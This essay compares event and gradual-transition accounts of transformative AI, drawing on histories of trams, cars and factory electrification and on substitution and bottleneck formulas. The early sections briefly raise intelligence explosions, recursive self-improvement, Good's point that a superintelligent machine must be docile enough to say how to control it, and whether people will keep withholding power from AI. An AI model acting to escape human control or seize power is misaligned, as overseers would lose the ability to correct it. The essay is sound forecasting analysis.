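# Transformative AI: a single event or a gradual sociotechnical transition?

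## Two accounts of how AI could transform society

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. People have argued since the 1960s about whether machines could cause such a change, and the debate now includes AI companies, governments, economists and historians of technology. Many of them agree that it could happen but disagree about how it would unfold over time. Some expect society to change when one AI system, or a handful, reaches a certain level of ability. Others expect the change to be spread over years or decades, at a pace set by institutions, infrastructure and users' habits.

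In the event account, the decisive change comes quickly and in few places, when AI crosses a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which people expect risks or effects to change in kind. If this account is right, a few developers have to finish most of the work of making AI safe before AI reaches the threshold. In the transition account, the decisive change comes over years or decades through many linked shifts in technology, rules, infrastructure and practice. The safety work would then last as long as the change does, and much of it would fall to people who don't train AI models.

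### What "transformative" means

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and defined it twice. The short definition goes by historical effect: AI qualifies if it sets off a transition at least as momentous as the coming of farming or of industry. The longer one lists three kinds of AI, any of which would qualify:

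- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

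Karnofsky concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other. For example, AI could meet the jobs criterion in tests while people still held all of those jobs. Transformative AI would then exist under the longer definition, but not under the short one until it had effects outside the laboratory. Much of the disagreement between the two accounts is about how long AI would meet only the longer definition.

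Both definitions are deliberately wider than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can, and wider than superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human one in virtually every domain. A system that only read scientific papers, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world while being very bad at many other tasks. But the term is narrow in the scale of change it requires. Open Philanthropy stressed in a later note that it meant an extremely large change, larger than what people usually mean by a "transformative technology".

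How large a change must be to count as transformative is still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) draws on economic history to identify three more precise properties. The core one is practical irreversibility, meaning that no group could undo the change, however motivated, knowledgeable and well resourced it was. Electricity meets this condition because removing it now would wreck healthcare and trade and very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale. The other two are breadth, or how many parts of life the change affects, and extremity, or how far it moves measures of human progress and well-being. Nuclear weapons changed warfare irreversibly but affected only a few domains, so AI with a comparable effect would be "narrowly transformative". AI on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine would be "transformative".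 Only AI on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution would be "radically transformative", which is the level Karnofsky's term refers to.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever caused radical change alone. Plant domestication and steam power seem to have started the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but it took clusters of technologies, interacting with society, to complete them. However, two cases are a small sample, and AI is arguably already a cluster, since language, vision and robotics all draw on the same methods. The paper leaves open whether lesser transformations must come first and serve as warnings, or whether a radical one could happen without them.

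### The two accounts at their strongest

The core of the event account comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In a passage quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, Good added that people would need to invent nothing more only if the machine were docile enough to tell them how to control it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs from human-level AI to superintelligence (decades or centuries) from moderate ones (months or years) and fast ones (minutes to days), as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely because,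 past a certain point, the system's own work would drive most of its further improvement. More recently, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) foresees a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Its publisher, the research group Forethought, warns that the resulting decisions would come far faster than human institutions can deliberate. Earlier technologies were adopted slowly, but according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), holders of this view argue that AGI could adapt itself to each organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. No earlier technology could do that, so past delays may be a poor guide.

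The best-known statement of the transition account is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its transformative effects to take decades because methods, applications and adoption each advance at their own speed. Their follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), disputes the idea of an AGI threshold. They argue that, unlike the atomic bomb, AGI will be neither obvious when it arrives nor immediate in its effects. Their argument distinguishes capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to modify the environment. A system's power depends on what people let it do. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on human beings, so no laboratory test can settle the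 question. Growth is similarly limited because the weakest sector holds back the rest. They add that invention alone is not enough, since steam power was invented in the Roman Empire without causing an industrial revolution. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, also records the optimists' argument that building a technology in stages is safer because people learn at each stage and can add controls.

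All of this is compatible with high expectations of AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. Their two-axis chart places people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take downstream bottlenecks, the slow parts of a process that limit the gain from speeding up the rest. They place themselves high on both. They put many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics in the corner with high potential and no serious bottlenecks, since both groups are described as believing that superintelligence would remove the obstacles. The opposite corner holds people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit them.

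Both accounts have weaknesses. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that is little evidence against the mechanism he described. Bostrom's case is more open to challenge. *Superintelligence 6* reconstructs it in ten steps and finds it unconvincing, especially the step from rapid early progress to an explosion. In the gradual account, the distinction between capability and power is sound as a definition, but it doesn't show that people will keep withholding power from AI once a competitor has stopped doing so. *AGI is not a milestone* relies on business incentives and regulation to prevent this, and those could fail. It also concedes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI and the cycle repeats, might be possible and might bring some discontinuities.

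The two accounts can also both be true, one after the other. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three sequences. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough, and superintelligence arrives in a world much like the present one. In a "turbocharged economy", AI first drives growth across many sectors and people learn by trial and error to handle autonomous systems. The intelligence explosion comes later, after society has already changed. In "epistemics first", AI becomes part of how people find information and make decisions before it acts much on its own. Forethought doubts the silent version because technological progress rarely makes large jumps, so weaker systems should cause considerable change first. It adds that uptake can still feel sudden once a technology is good enough.

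### How large technologies have replaced each other

Scholars of innovation have a framework for such changes called the multi-level perspective, which Frank Geels set out in 2002 in a study of how steamships replaced sailing ships. Its unit of analysis is the sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the infrastructure, rules, firms, skills and habits that let it serve a purpose such as transport. Sailing ships, for example, depended on harbours, crews who could handle sails, insurers who knew the risks and merchants who planned around the winds.

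Geels distinguishes three levels. A *niche* is a protected or specialised use in which a new technology can improve before it competes widely. The *regime* is the established rules and routines that keep a sociotechnical system stable. Engineers know what a good design looks like, firms have invested in it, and regulators have written rules around it, so most innovation in a regime improves what already exists. The *landscape* is the wider conditions, such as urban growth or war, that no actor in the system controls.

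A transition runs through four phases:

1. Inventors experiment in niches. Designs vary, performance is poor and many attempts fail. Early steamboats worked on rivers and canals and as harbour tugs, where a sailing ship's dependence on wind was a nuisance.
2. The technology finds a small market that pays for its particular strength, and a community of engineers settles on common designs. For ocean steamers this market was mail and passengers, where regular arrival justified the cost of coal, and the British government paid subsidies for carrying the post.
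3. The technology breaks out and competes with the regime head on. That takes improvement from within and an opening from outside. Steamships gained from better engines and iron hulls, and also from mass emigration to America and, in 1869, from the Suez Canal, which suited sailing ships badly.
4. The newcomer replaces the old regime, and everything around it reorganises. Ports deepened, coaling stations spread and shipyards changed trades.

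Geels argues that no single cause drives a transition. A promising niche technology can stay small for decades if the regime is working well. If pressure from the landscape comes before an alternative is mature, the regime mostly responds by fixing its own problems. Transitions happen when developments at all three levels align and reinforce one another. In shipping, for example, more passengers pay for better engines, which make longer routes profitable, which justify deeper harbours. Critics find the levels hard to apply, but the framework adds a description the transition account otherwise lacks of which parts of society change slowly and how they eventually change. In the framework's terms, the event account has to claim that one niche technology could become strong enough to transform the regimes, whatever state they are in.

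Two people who both predict that AI will bring a "regime shift" may be predicting opposite things, because the term's meaning varies by field. In ecology, a regime shift is an abrupt change, though its cause may build up gradually. For example, a shallow lake can take in fertiliser for years with little visible change, then quickly turn from clear to murky, and cutting the fertiliser back to its earlier level will not clear it. In transition studies, a regime shift usually takes decades.

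### A curve for replacement and a formula for bottlenecks

Many replacements follow a simple curve, which the engineers John Fisher and Robert Pry made popular in 1971. Let *f* be the newcomer's share of a market. Suppose the share grows in proportion both to those who have already switched and to those who have not, so that its rate of growth is *a* × *f* × (1 − *f*). The solution is the logistic substitution curve:

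f/(1 − f) = exp(at + b)

Here *t* is time, *a* sets the speed, and *b* sets the date of the halfway point, *t* = −*b*/*a*. The logarithm of the left-hand side plotted against time is a straight line with slope *a*, which makes the pattern easy to check. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*a*, or about 15 years if *a* is 0.3 a year. At that rate, the earlier climb from 1% to 10% takes about eight years.

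At 1% the newcomer gains about 0.3 percentage points a year, and at 50% it gains 7.5. Someone living through the replacement would see almost nothing for years and then what looked like a sudden event, although the underlying rate, *a*, had not changed. A steep stretch in the middle is therefore not evidence of a threshold, but a bend in the straight line would be, because it would mean that *a* had risen. The curve describes the replacement without explaining it, and it assumes that the newcomer ends up with the whole market. It also tracks only shares, so the old technology can lose share for years while its absolute numbers still grow.

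The other tool is the bottleneck formula, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl framed in 1967 for machines with several processors. Take a job that lasts one unit of time and speed up a share *s* of it by a factor *k*. That share now takes *s*/*k*, the rest still takes 1 − *s*, and the overall gain is:

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

With *s* = 0.5, speeding up the fast half tenfold gives an overall gain of 1.8, and speeding it up a hundredfold gives 1.98. The overall gain cannot exceed 2, however large the speed-up. The limit is 10 with *s* = 0.9 and 100 with *s* = 0.99.

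The formula expresses the transition account. If clinical trials, permits or retraining take up half of the time, even brilliant AI can at most double the pace. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has made much the same objection to Bostrom, as *Superintelligence 6* notes, arguing that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes. The formula also shows why holders of the event account care so much about complete automation. Automating 99% of the work instead of 90% raises the maximum speedup tenfold, so most of the gain comes with the last few tasks, and it could come abruptly. The formula treats *s* as fixed, but organisations can change it by dropping steps, running them in parallel or redesigning the job. It also leaves out the feedback that models of an intelligence explosion focus on, in which the work produces better tools for doing the work.

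### Four curves that can move apart

"AI progress" covers four things that can move at different speeds: what AI can do, who uses it, how institutions change, and what happens to people as a result. Treating them as one quantity causes much confusion. Each of the four offers a way to test the two accounts.

| Curve | What to measure | Counts for the event account | Counts for the transition account |
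|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Performance on tests and on real work | A jump that earlier trends did not predict, above all once AI does its own research | Improvement along the trend, uneven from one kind of task to another |
| Use | Share of people, firms or tasks | The slope *a* rises in many sectors soon after a gain in capability | Steady slopes that differ from sector to sector |
| Institutions | Laws, liability, job design, training | Large effects arrive while rules and organisations stay as they were | Effects wait for rules and organisations, and follow when these change |
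| Outcomes | Growth, wages, health, safety | A break in trend across many sectors within a few years of a threshold | Gains and harms that come late and sector by sector |

The capability curve attracts the most attention but does the least to distinguish the two accounts. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes a forecastability test: AI remains on the path of ordinary technologies as long as simple scaling models, which predict performance from the resources that go into training, keep working. This is a fair test of whether progress is smooth but a weak test of whether the effects will be, because steady progress can have sudden effects, as the steady flow of fertiliser did in the lake. A sudden jump in capability would not settle much either, since Kapoor and colleagues already expect rapid gains and place the delay at a later stage. The lags between the curves are more useful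 evidence. Outcomes that follow a leap in capability within months would count heavily against the transition account, while a lag that stays at years through repeated leaps would count heavily against the event account.

AI use is easy to overstate because a worker who opens a chatbot once a week and a firm that has rebuilt its business around AI can both count as users. The growth rate of AI use is meaningful only if use is measured as the share of work done with AI.

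Sudden institutional change can also mislead observers, because it could happen before AI crosses any technological threshold. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of such a threshold could itself cause a social rupture, through political mobilisation and the reaction against it. Laws, alliances and careers might then change abruptly. The discontinuity would be real, but it would result from people's beliefs about AI, so it would fit neither account well. Jedlička criticises the gradual scenarios in particular for leaving out serious social conflict.

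Outcomes should decide between the two accounts, but the two sides disagree about what present figures can show. Sceptics of rapid change point to the modest effect of AI on productivity so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that proponents reply that electricity also took decades to raise productivity, that people are adopting AI much faster, and that today's statistics are no evidence about systems that could remove their own obstacles. The last reply is reasonable, but it also prevents proponents from citing fast results today as support for the event account. They can make that account testable only by naming a threshold in advance and saying how soon afterwards outcomes should change. The transition account needs similar tests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal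 technology, which is the right aim. But their account allows "decades" for the change, and a forecast that long needs milestones along the way so that people can tell if it is failing.

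## From horses to cars in American cities, 1860–1930

American cities moved from horses to petrol cars between 1860 and 1930. Frank Geels traced this change in *The Dynamics of Transitions in Socio-Technical Systems* (2005), using the multi-level perspective he had earlier applied to steamships. He argues that electric trams and bicycles came between the horse and the car, and that they changed streets, paving and travel habits in ways that later helped the car. The transition took about 70 years, but one replacement within it took only about ten.

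### The horse-drawn city, 1860–1885

Most people in American cities in 1860 walked. The rich kept carriages, and people with a little money to spare rode in horse trams, passenger cars pulled along rails in the street. By the early 1880s, according to Invention & Technology's *Horse Power*, the country had 415 street railways with 18,000 cars and 100,000 horses, and they carried 1.2 billion passengers a year. The railways had between five and six horses for every car because a horse could pull for only a few hours a day. The companies had to feed and stable the animals, and in 1872 an epidemic of horse influenza stopped trams in many cities. Horses also fouled the streets at a time when doctors and reformers were campaigning for cleaner ones. *Street-railways*, a report on Massachusetts from about 1899, gives horse cars an average speed of less than seven miles an hour, too slow to connect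 towns unless they were close together.

Meanwhile, immigration and industry were filling the cities, and middle-class families wanted to live outside the crowded centres. In Geels's terms, these landscape changes put pressure on the regime before any alternative was mature. Tram companies tried small steam engines, which frightened horses, and moving underground cables, which were so expensive to lay that they suited only busy routes.

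### The electric tram, 1888–1902

In 1888 the engineer Frank Sprague opened an electric tram system in Richmond, Virginia, the first large one to work reliably. Henry Whitney, whose company ran most of Boston's trams, visited Richmond that year and chose electricity over cables. Many other operators soon did the same. According to census figures reprinted in Hopkins and Bond's *Scientific American Reference Book*, the electric share of the country's street-railway track rose from 16% in 1890 (1,262 of 8,123 miles) to 97% in 1902 (21,920 of 22,589 miles).

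These two points are enough to fit the logistic substitution curve. The logarithm of *f*/(1 − *f*) rose from −1.69 to 3.49 in 12 years, so *a* was about 0.43 a year. At that rate, replacement takes about ten years to go from 10% to 90% and reaches the halfway point in 1894. But any two points lie on a straight line, so this calculation doesn't show that the replacement followed the curve. The yearly figures for Massachusetts and the Boston district in *Street-railways* allow a better test. In the table, *a* comes from the first and last year of each series.

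| Area | Years | Electric share of track | Growth of all track | *a* per year | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1890–1902 | 16% to 97% | 178% | 0.43 | 10 years |
| Massachusetts | 1890–1898 | 26% to 99% | 160% | 0.67 | 6.5 years |
| Boston district | 1889–1898 | 12% to 97% | 19% | 0.60 | 7 years |

The Massachusetts points lie fairly close to a straight line, though the slope fell from 0.84 before 1893 to 0.57 after it. A threshold partway through would have made the slope rise. Projecting the national curve back to 1888 puts about 7% of track under electric power, but electric lines were then still a handful of small experiments. So there was a burst at the start, just after Richmond, and then a steady replacement.

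The change was fast partly because the tram companies wanted it. Electricity let them sell their horses and run faster trams, and the switch was profitable even without new customers. Electrical manufacturers wanted to sell equipment, and land speculators wanted lines out to the fields where they planned to build houses.

Existing tracks helped too, but only to a limited extent. In the Boston district, total track hardly grew, so most of the new electric mileage came from converting horse lines. Nationally, track nearly tripled, and conversions can account for at most 30% of the added electric mileage. Companies built the rest, much of it in the countryside. *Street And Electric Railways In The United States 1902* notes that street railways had been almost entirely urban in 1890. Still, if nobody had laid new track, converting the old lines would have brought the electric share of track to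 about 92%.

Electric streetcars were also cheaper to run. Geels reports that the cost per car-mile fell from 8–11 cents with horses to 1.5 cents with electricity. Scientific American's *Electric Street Cars Are More Efficient Than Horses*, first printed in June 1899, shows a much smaller percentage fall in New York, where total operating cost was 17.89 cents per mile for horse cars and 10.06 for electric ones. The two sets of figures agree if Geels's cover only the cost of moving the car. All other costs would then be 7 to 10 cents per mile on a horse line and about 8.6 cents on an electric one. The bottleneck formula applies here to money instead of time. The cost of traction fell by more than 80%, but operators still had to pay for crews, cars and track, so the total fell by 44%, which was still a large saving for a business with thin margins.

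New York also shows how much local rules mattered. Manhattan banned overhead wires, so streetcar companies there had to bury the electric supply in a conduit under the street. A decade after Richmond electrified its streetcars, horses still powered a third of New York's streetcar mileage.

Electrification is the closest thing to an event in this history, since one convincing demonstration set it off and firms acted within months. But it left most of the system in place. The same companies ran cars on rails along fixed routes, and passengers still waited at stops and paid a fare. A later paper by Geels, *Disruption and low-carbon system transformation*, warns against confusing the speed of a change with its size, because a long series of gradual changes can also transform a system. The car spread more slowly than the tram's electric motor but changed far more than the motor did on its own.

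### What trams and bicycles changed first

City streets in the 1880s were places to trade, talk and play as well as to travel. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how, by the end of the century, private carriages, trams, telephone lines and water pipes all depended on the same streets, as did pedestrians, pushcart sellers and children. Electric trams made sharing the streets more dangerous. Street railways killed 1,218 people in 1902, 831 of whom were neither passengers nor employees, according to the Census Bureau's *Number Of Operating And Lessor Companies By States*. City people were therefore already living with deaths from fast, heavy vehicles when the whole country had only 23,000 cars.

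Trams also gave people new reasons to travel. They let families live farther from work, and *Street-railways* reports that on Sundays and holidays large crowds rode "simply for the sake of the ride". Companies opened parks at the ends of their lines to attract more of these riders.

Bicycles let people travel where and when they liked, which trams could not. The "safety" bicycle, with two equal wheels and air-filled tyres, set off a boom in the 1890s. Cyclists touring the countryside found the roads terrible, and their Good Roads movement lobbied for better surfaces before there were enough drivers to do so. In cities, engineers were laying smooth asphalt, partly because it was easier to clean than stone blocks. Bicycle makers contributed ball bearings, chain drives, air-filled tyres and precise metalworking to the car industry, and many of the first car manufacturers came from the bicycle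 trade.

All this is evidence against the view that the car simply replaced the horse. A driver with a 1900 car in 1870 would have found rough stone streets, no repair shops and few people who thought of travel as a pastime. Geels's sequence can still be overstated. Trams and bicycles made faster traffic familiar, but they did not settle who had the right to use the street, which people fought over in the 1920s.

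### Why petrol cars beat electric and steam cars

In 1900, American makers sold 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars. By 1905, petrol cars made up more than four-fifths of a much larger market.

Each type had begun in its own niche. Electric cars were quiet, clean and easy to start, so people used them as city cabs and for social visits and drives in the park. Steam cars were powerful, but drivers had to wait for the boiler to heat up and stop often for water. Petrol cars were noisy, smelly and hard to start, with a hand crank that could break an arm. But they were fast and could go a long way, which suited racing and touring. Touring was the niche that grew. Wealthy buyers wanted the bicycle's freedom without the pedalling, and they saw a breakdown on a country road as part of the adventure.

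The countryside suited petrol cars in other ways. General stores already sold petrol for stoves, cleaning and farm engines, while electricity was still rare outside the towns. Farmers and village mechanics who could mend a stationary engine or a bicycle could usually get a car going again. Each new petrol car made it more worthwhile for a shop to stock fuel and parts, which made the next car more useful.

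Petrol cars had won most of the market years before Cadillac introduced the electric starter for its 1912 models. People often credit the starter with killing the electric car, but it only removed the electric car's best remaining selling point in the city, its ease of use.

Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used data on more than 36,000 car models produced by American makers between 1895 and 1942 to estimate what led manufacturers to choose one kind of engine over another. They found that the slow growth of the electricity grid had a large effect. In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, they explain that electric cars cost more, but not in relation to their performance, and that by the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. They also simulated what would have happened if the grid had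 spread 15 or 20 years earlier. This shifted the balance towards electric cars, above all in large cities, while petrol cars kept the touring and rural markets. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, puts the electric share in the 20-year case at 68–79%.

Those percentages call for some caution because the simulation changes only one condition, whereas an earlier grid would also have changed much about where people lived and what they bought. The simulation also relies on relationships estimated from a world where petrol won. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size because Geels, using quite different evidence, also found that petrol won in places that drivers wanted to reach but that did not yet have electricity.

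### Chance, path dependence and lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur offered a different explanation in the 1980s, suggesting that petrol might have won by luck. When a technology improves or becomes more useful with each adoption, it has increasing returns, and a small early lead can decide which technology wins.

In a simplified version of Arthur's model, half of all buyers naturally prefer petrol cars by a margin *m*, and the other half prefer electric cars by the same margin. Each car already sold adds an amount *r* to the value of its type, through better parts, more fuel stops and more mechanics. Buyers arrive in random order and at first follow their own taste, so the difference in sales between the two types rises and falls at random. Once one type leads by more than *m*/*r* cars, every later buyer chooses it, including those who naturally prefer the other type. If *m*/*r* is 100,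 reaching that lead takes about 10,000 sales on average. In this model, one type is certain to take over the market, and each has an equal chance of doing so.

This is path dependence, where the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as the merits of the options. The end state is lock-in, in which leaving the chosen path is too costly or pointless for any one buyer or firm, even if everyone would gain from switching together.

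The lock-in half of the argument fits the car well, but the luck half fits less well. One accident cited in this literature is a 1914 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which led authorities to remove the horse troughs where steam-car drivers took on water, but steam had already been losing for a decade. The model's outcome is a coin toss only if buyers are evenly divided, and in practice touring was growing and petrol was already on sale across the countryside. Under those conditions the model still ends in lock-in, but petrol is the likely winner. Taalbi and Nielsen's result is path-dependent but not accidental, because the winner depended on which infrastructure was in place when manufacturers made their choice.

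Car adoption was still at a very early stage in 1905. The Federal Highway Administration's table *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) lists 77,400 cars for that year, about a third of one per cent of the number in 1930.

### Mass motoring, 1914–1930

Henry Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and began building it on a moving assembly line in 1913. Its price fell from $850 to under $300 by the mid-1920s. Registrations in the FHWA table rose from 458,000 cars in 1910 to 8.1 million in 1920 and 23 million in 1930, or about one for every five people. Annual growth in the number of cars slowed from about 50% in the 1900s to 33% in the 1910s and 11% in the 1920s, so the figures don't show a threshold at Ford's factory. Cars changed daily life the most in the 1920s, when 15 million were added but percentage growth was slowest.

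Geels describes how the car went from a rich person's toy to a farmer's tool, and then to an ordinary means of commuting and shopping. Closed bodies made it usable in winter, and instalment credit let families without savings buy one.

Inflation and competition from cars hurt the tram companies. Many had agreed with their cities to charge five cents a ride and to pave the street between their rails. Wartime inflation made the fare too low, and drivers used the paving for free. Car owners had already begun driving along tram routes in 1914 to pick up passengers at the same price. Electric trams had spread through the cities in about ten years, and within a generation they were in steep decline. Electric railways had 31,000 miles of route in 1922 and 14,000 in 1937.

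Cars also needed the street. By 1923, motor vehicles were killing 17,000 to 18,000 people a year, three-quarters of them pedestrians, the historian Peter Norton says in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*. Most city residents blamed the drivers. Norton recounts in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, feared this anger would lead to crippling laws, so he tried to persuade people that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon". Motor clubs and the car industry promoted the word "jaywalker", an obscure Midwestern insult, for people who walked in the street as they always had. Norton told the University of Virginia (2006) that by 1930 most people agreed, some grudgingly, that streets were chiefly for motor traffic.

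The car industry had to win an argument about rights and blame to bring this about, because no improvement in the car could have done it. A city that decided against the industry could have kept cars slow.

### When the safety rules came

The first rules came almost as soon as there were cars. In 1901 New York became the first state to require number plates, though owners had to make or buy their own, according to The Henry Ford's *New York License Plate, 1901*. The same year, Connecticut limited cars to 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 elsewhere. Its drivers also had to slow down for horses and stop if one looked frightened (Today in CT History, 2019). New York City adopted a full traffic code in 1903.

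Rules adopted early in one place could take decades to reach the rest of the country. The federal table *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997) shows that by 1930, 22 of the 48 states had a licence law and only 13 tested drivers. Missouri required licences from 1903 but gave no test until 1952. A dozen states still had no speed limit in 1930, according to *Connecticut enacts first speed limit law*. FHWA's *Driver Licensing* reports that every state has required a licence since 1954 and a test since 1959.

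Nearly all of these rules applied to drivers. Manufacturers controlled vehicle design until 1966, when Congress authorized the federal government to set safety standards for cars and roads. By then the country had 78 million cars. CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999) credits the new approach to William Haddon, the physician who first ran the federal road safety bureau. Haddon studied crashes as epidemiologists study disease, looking at the person, the vehicle and the road before, during and after the impact. Preventing drivers' mistakes became only one of many ways to reduce harm. Manufacturers added headrests, seat belts, shatter-resistant windshields and energy-absorbing steering columns, and road builders put up barriers and breakaway poles.

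Traffic deaths in the United States fell from 18 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997, according to the CDC. Federal figures put the rate at about 5.5 in 1966, so roughly three-quarters of the fall came before there was any federal vehicle standard, as roads, cars and drivers improved piecemeal. The first federal standards applied to cars built from 1968, and most cars on the road in 1970 were older than that. The standards probably saved a great many lives over the following decades, but they can't explain all of the early drop.

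The delay still did harm, because simple protections such as seat belts were feasible long before 1966. Norton's history suggests that the delay happened partly because the public blamed careless walkers and bad drivers for the deaths, so few people asked how the car itself injured people in a crash.

### What was locked in by 1930

By 1930 the petrol car no longer had to be the best choice to dominate. Filling stations and garages lined the roads. Developers were building suburbs without tram service, and shops were moving to where customers could park. Every state taxed petrol by 1929 and most spent the money on roads, so more driving paid for more roads, which led to more driving. Engineers, mechanics and traffic police had trained only for this system.

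Federal loans under the New Deal helped bring power lines to rural areas in the 1930s, but Taalbi and Nielsen find that by then the grid's growth no longer moved manufacturers back towards electric cars. The expansion came two or three decades too late to change the choice of petrol over electric. In 2021, electric models were still a negligible part of the American car fleet, and Taalbi and Nielsen estimated that each new petrol car would stay on the road for about 20 years.

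## Electric power in factories and the end of coal power in Britain

American factories switched from steam to electric power in roughly the same years that cars took over American streets. The switch took about 30 years, and most of the gain in productivity came in the last ten. Between 2012 and 2024, Britain cut coal's share of its electricity from about two-fifths to zero. Factory owners had to rebuild their workplaces to get the full benefit of electric power, whereas British electricity users did not have to change anything.

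### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In 1880 a typical large factory ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned metal "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

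Manufacturers replaced this system in three stages:

1. **Electric line shaft drive.** From about 1883, some owners used an electric motor to turn the old shafts. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing belts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.
2. **Group drive.** In the 1890s, engineers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting. Each workshop could stop its machines without affecting the others, and coal use typically fell by 20–25%.
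3. **Unit drive.** Each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared. A few manufacturers did this before 1900, but it became the most common method only after the First World War.

The stages overlapped for a long time. A General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

### When productivity rose

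The economic historian Paul David made this history famous with *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists at the time were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even though computers were spreading quickly. David answered that electricity had also taken decades to raise productivity, because factories had to change before they could make good use of it.

The table uses the horsepower and productivity figures in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. *a* is the slope of the logistic substitution curve, calculated separately for each decade. Electricity's share in 1889 was under 1%.

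| Year | Electric share of factory power | *a* over the previous decade | Yearly growth in output per hour over the previous decade | Change in output per unit of capital over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 0.29 | 1.4% | −10% |
| 1909 | 25% | 0.19 | 1.3% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | 0.12 | 1.1% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | 0.12 | 5.6% | +52% |
| 1939 | 86% | 0.05 | 2.0% (to 1937) | +21% (to 1937) |

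By 1919 more than half of factory power was electric, yet output per hour was growing no faster than before. Over the next ten years, manufacturers raised output by 64% with slightly fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital. Electricity's spread did not speed up in that decade. The logistic slope of its share of factory power averaged about 0.14 a year from 1899 to 1929. At that rate, the share takes 31 years to rise from 10% to 90%, three times as long as for electric trams.

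The horsepower figures don't show the change that David and Devine think mattered most, the move to unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. The figures count a motor turning an old line shaft the same as motors on individual machines, and nobody collected full statistics on how factories distributed their power. Devine therefore dates the spread of unit drive from indirect evidence, such as debates among engineers and the design of machine tools. Another clue is the 36% rise in power capacity per unit of capital in the 1920s. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, in which one motor ran several machines, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. For the same reason, electricity's share of capacity in 1929 somewhat overstates how much steam power it had replaced.

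David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity (output relative to the combined input of labour and capital) in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade.

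A slow transition can produce a sudden change in outcomes that looks like what the event account predicts. When the trend broke across so many industries, factories had been using electric motors for more than 35 years, and no sudden improvement in the motor had come just before the break.

### Why the gain needed new buildings, machines and skills

Cheaper power could not have raised productivity by much. Driving the machinery made up less than a tenth of a factory's production costs, and Devine thinks it was nearer a twentieth. If so, the bottleneck formula implies that even free power would have cut total costs by only about 5%. Yet F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Crocker was summarising manufacturers' own estimates, so these were probably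 some of the better cases.

Most of the extra output came from rearranging the work. Without shafts overhead, managers could place machines in the order in which materials passed through them. This saved a great deal of carrying, which accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill, according to a 1934 estimate. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor, and new factories could be single-storey, with lighter walls and roofs.

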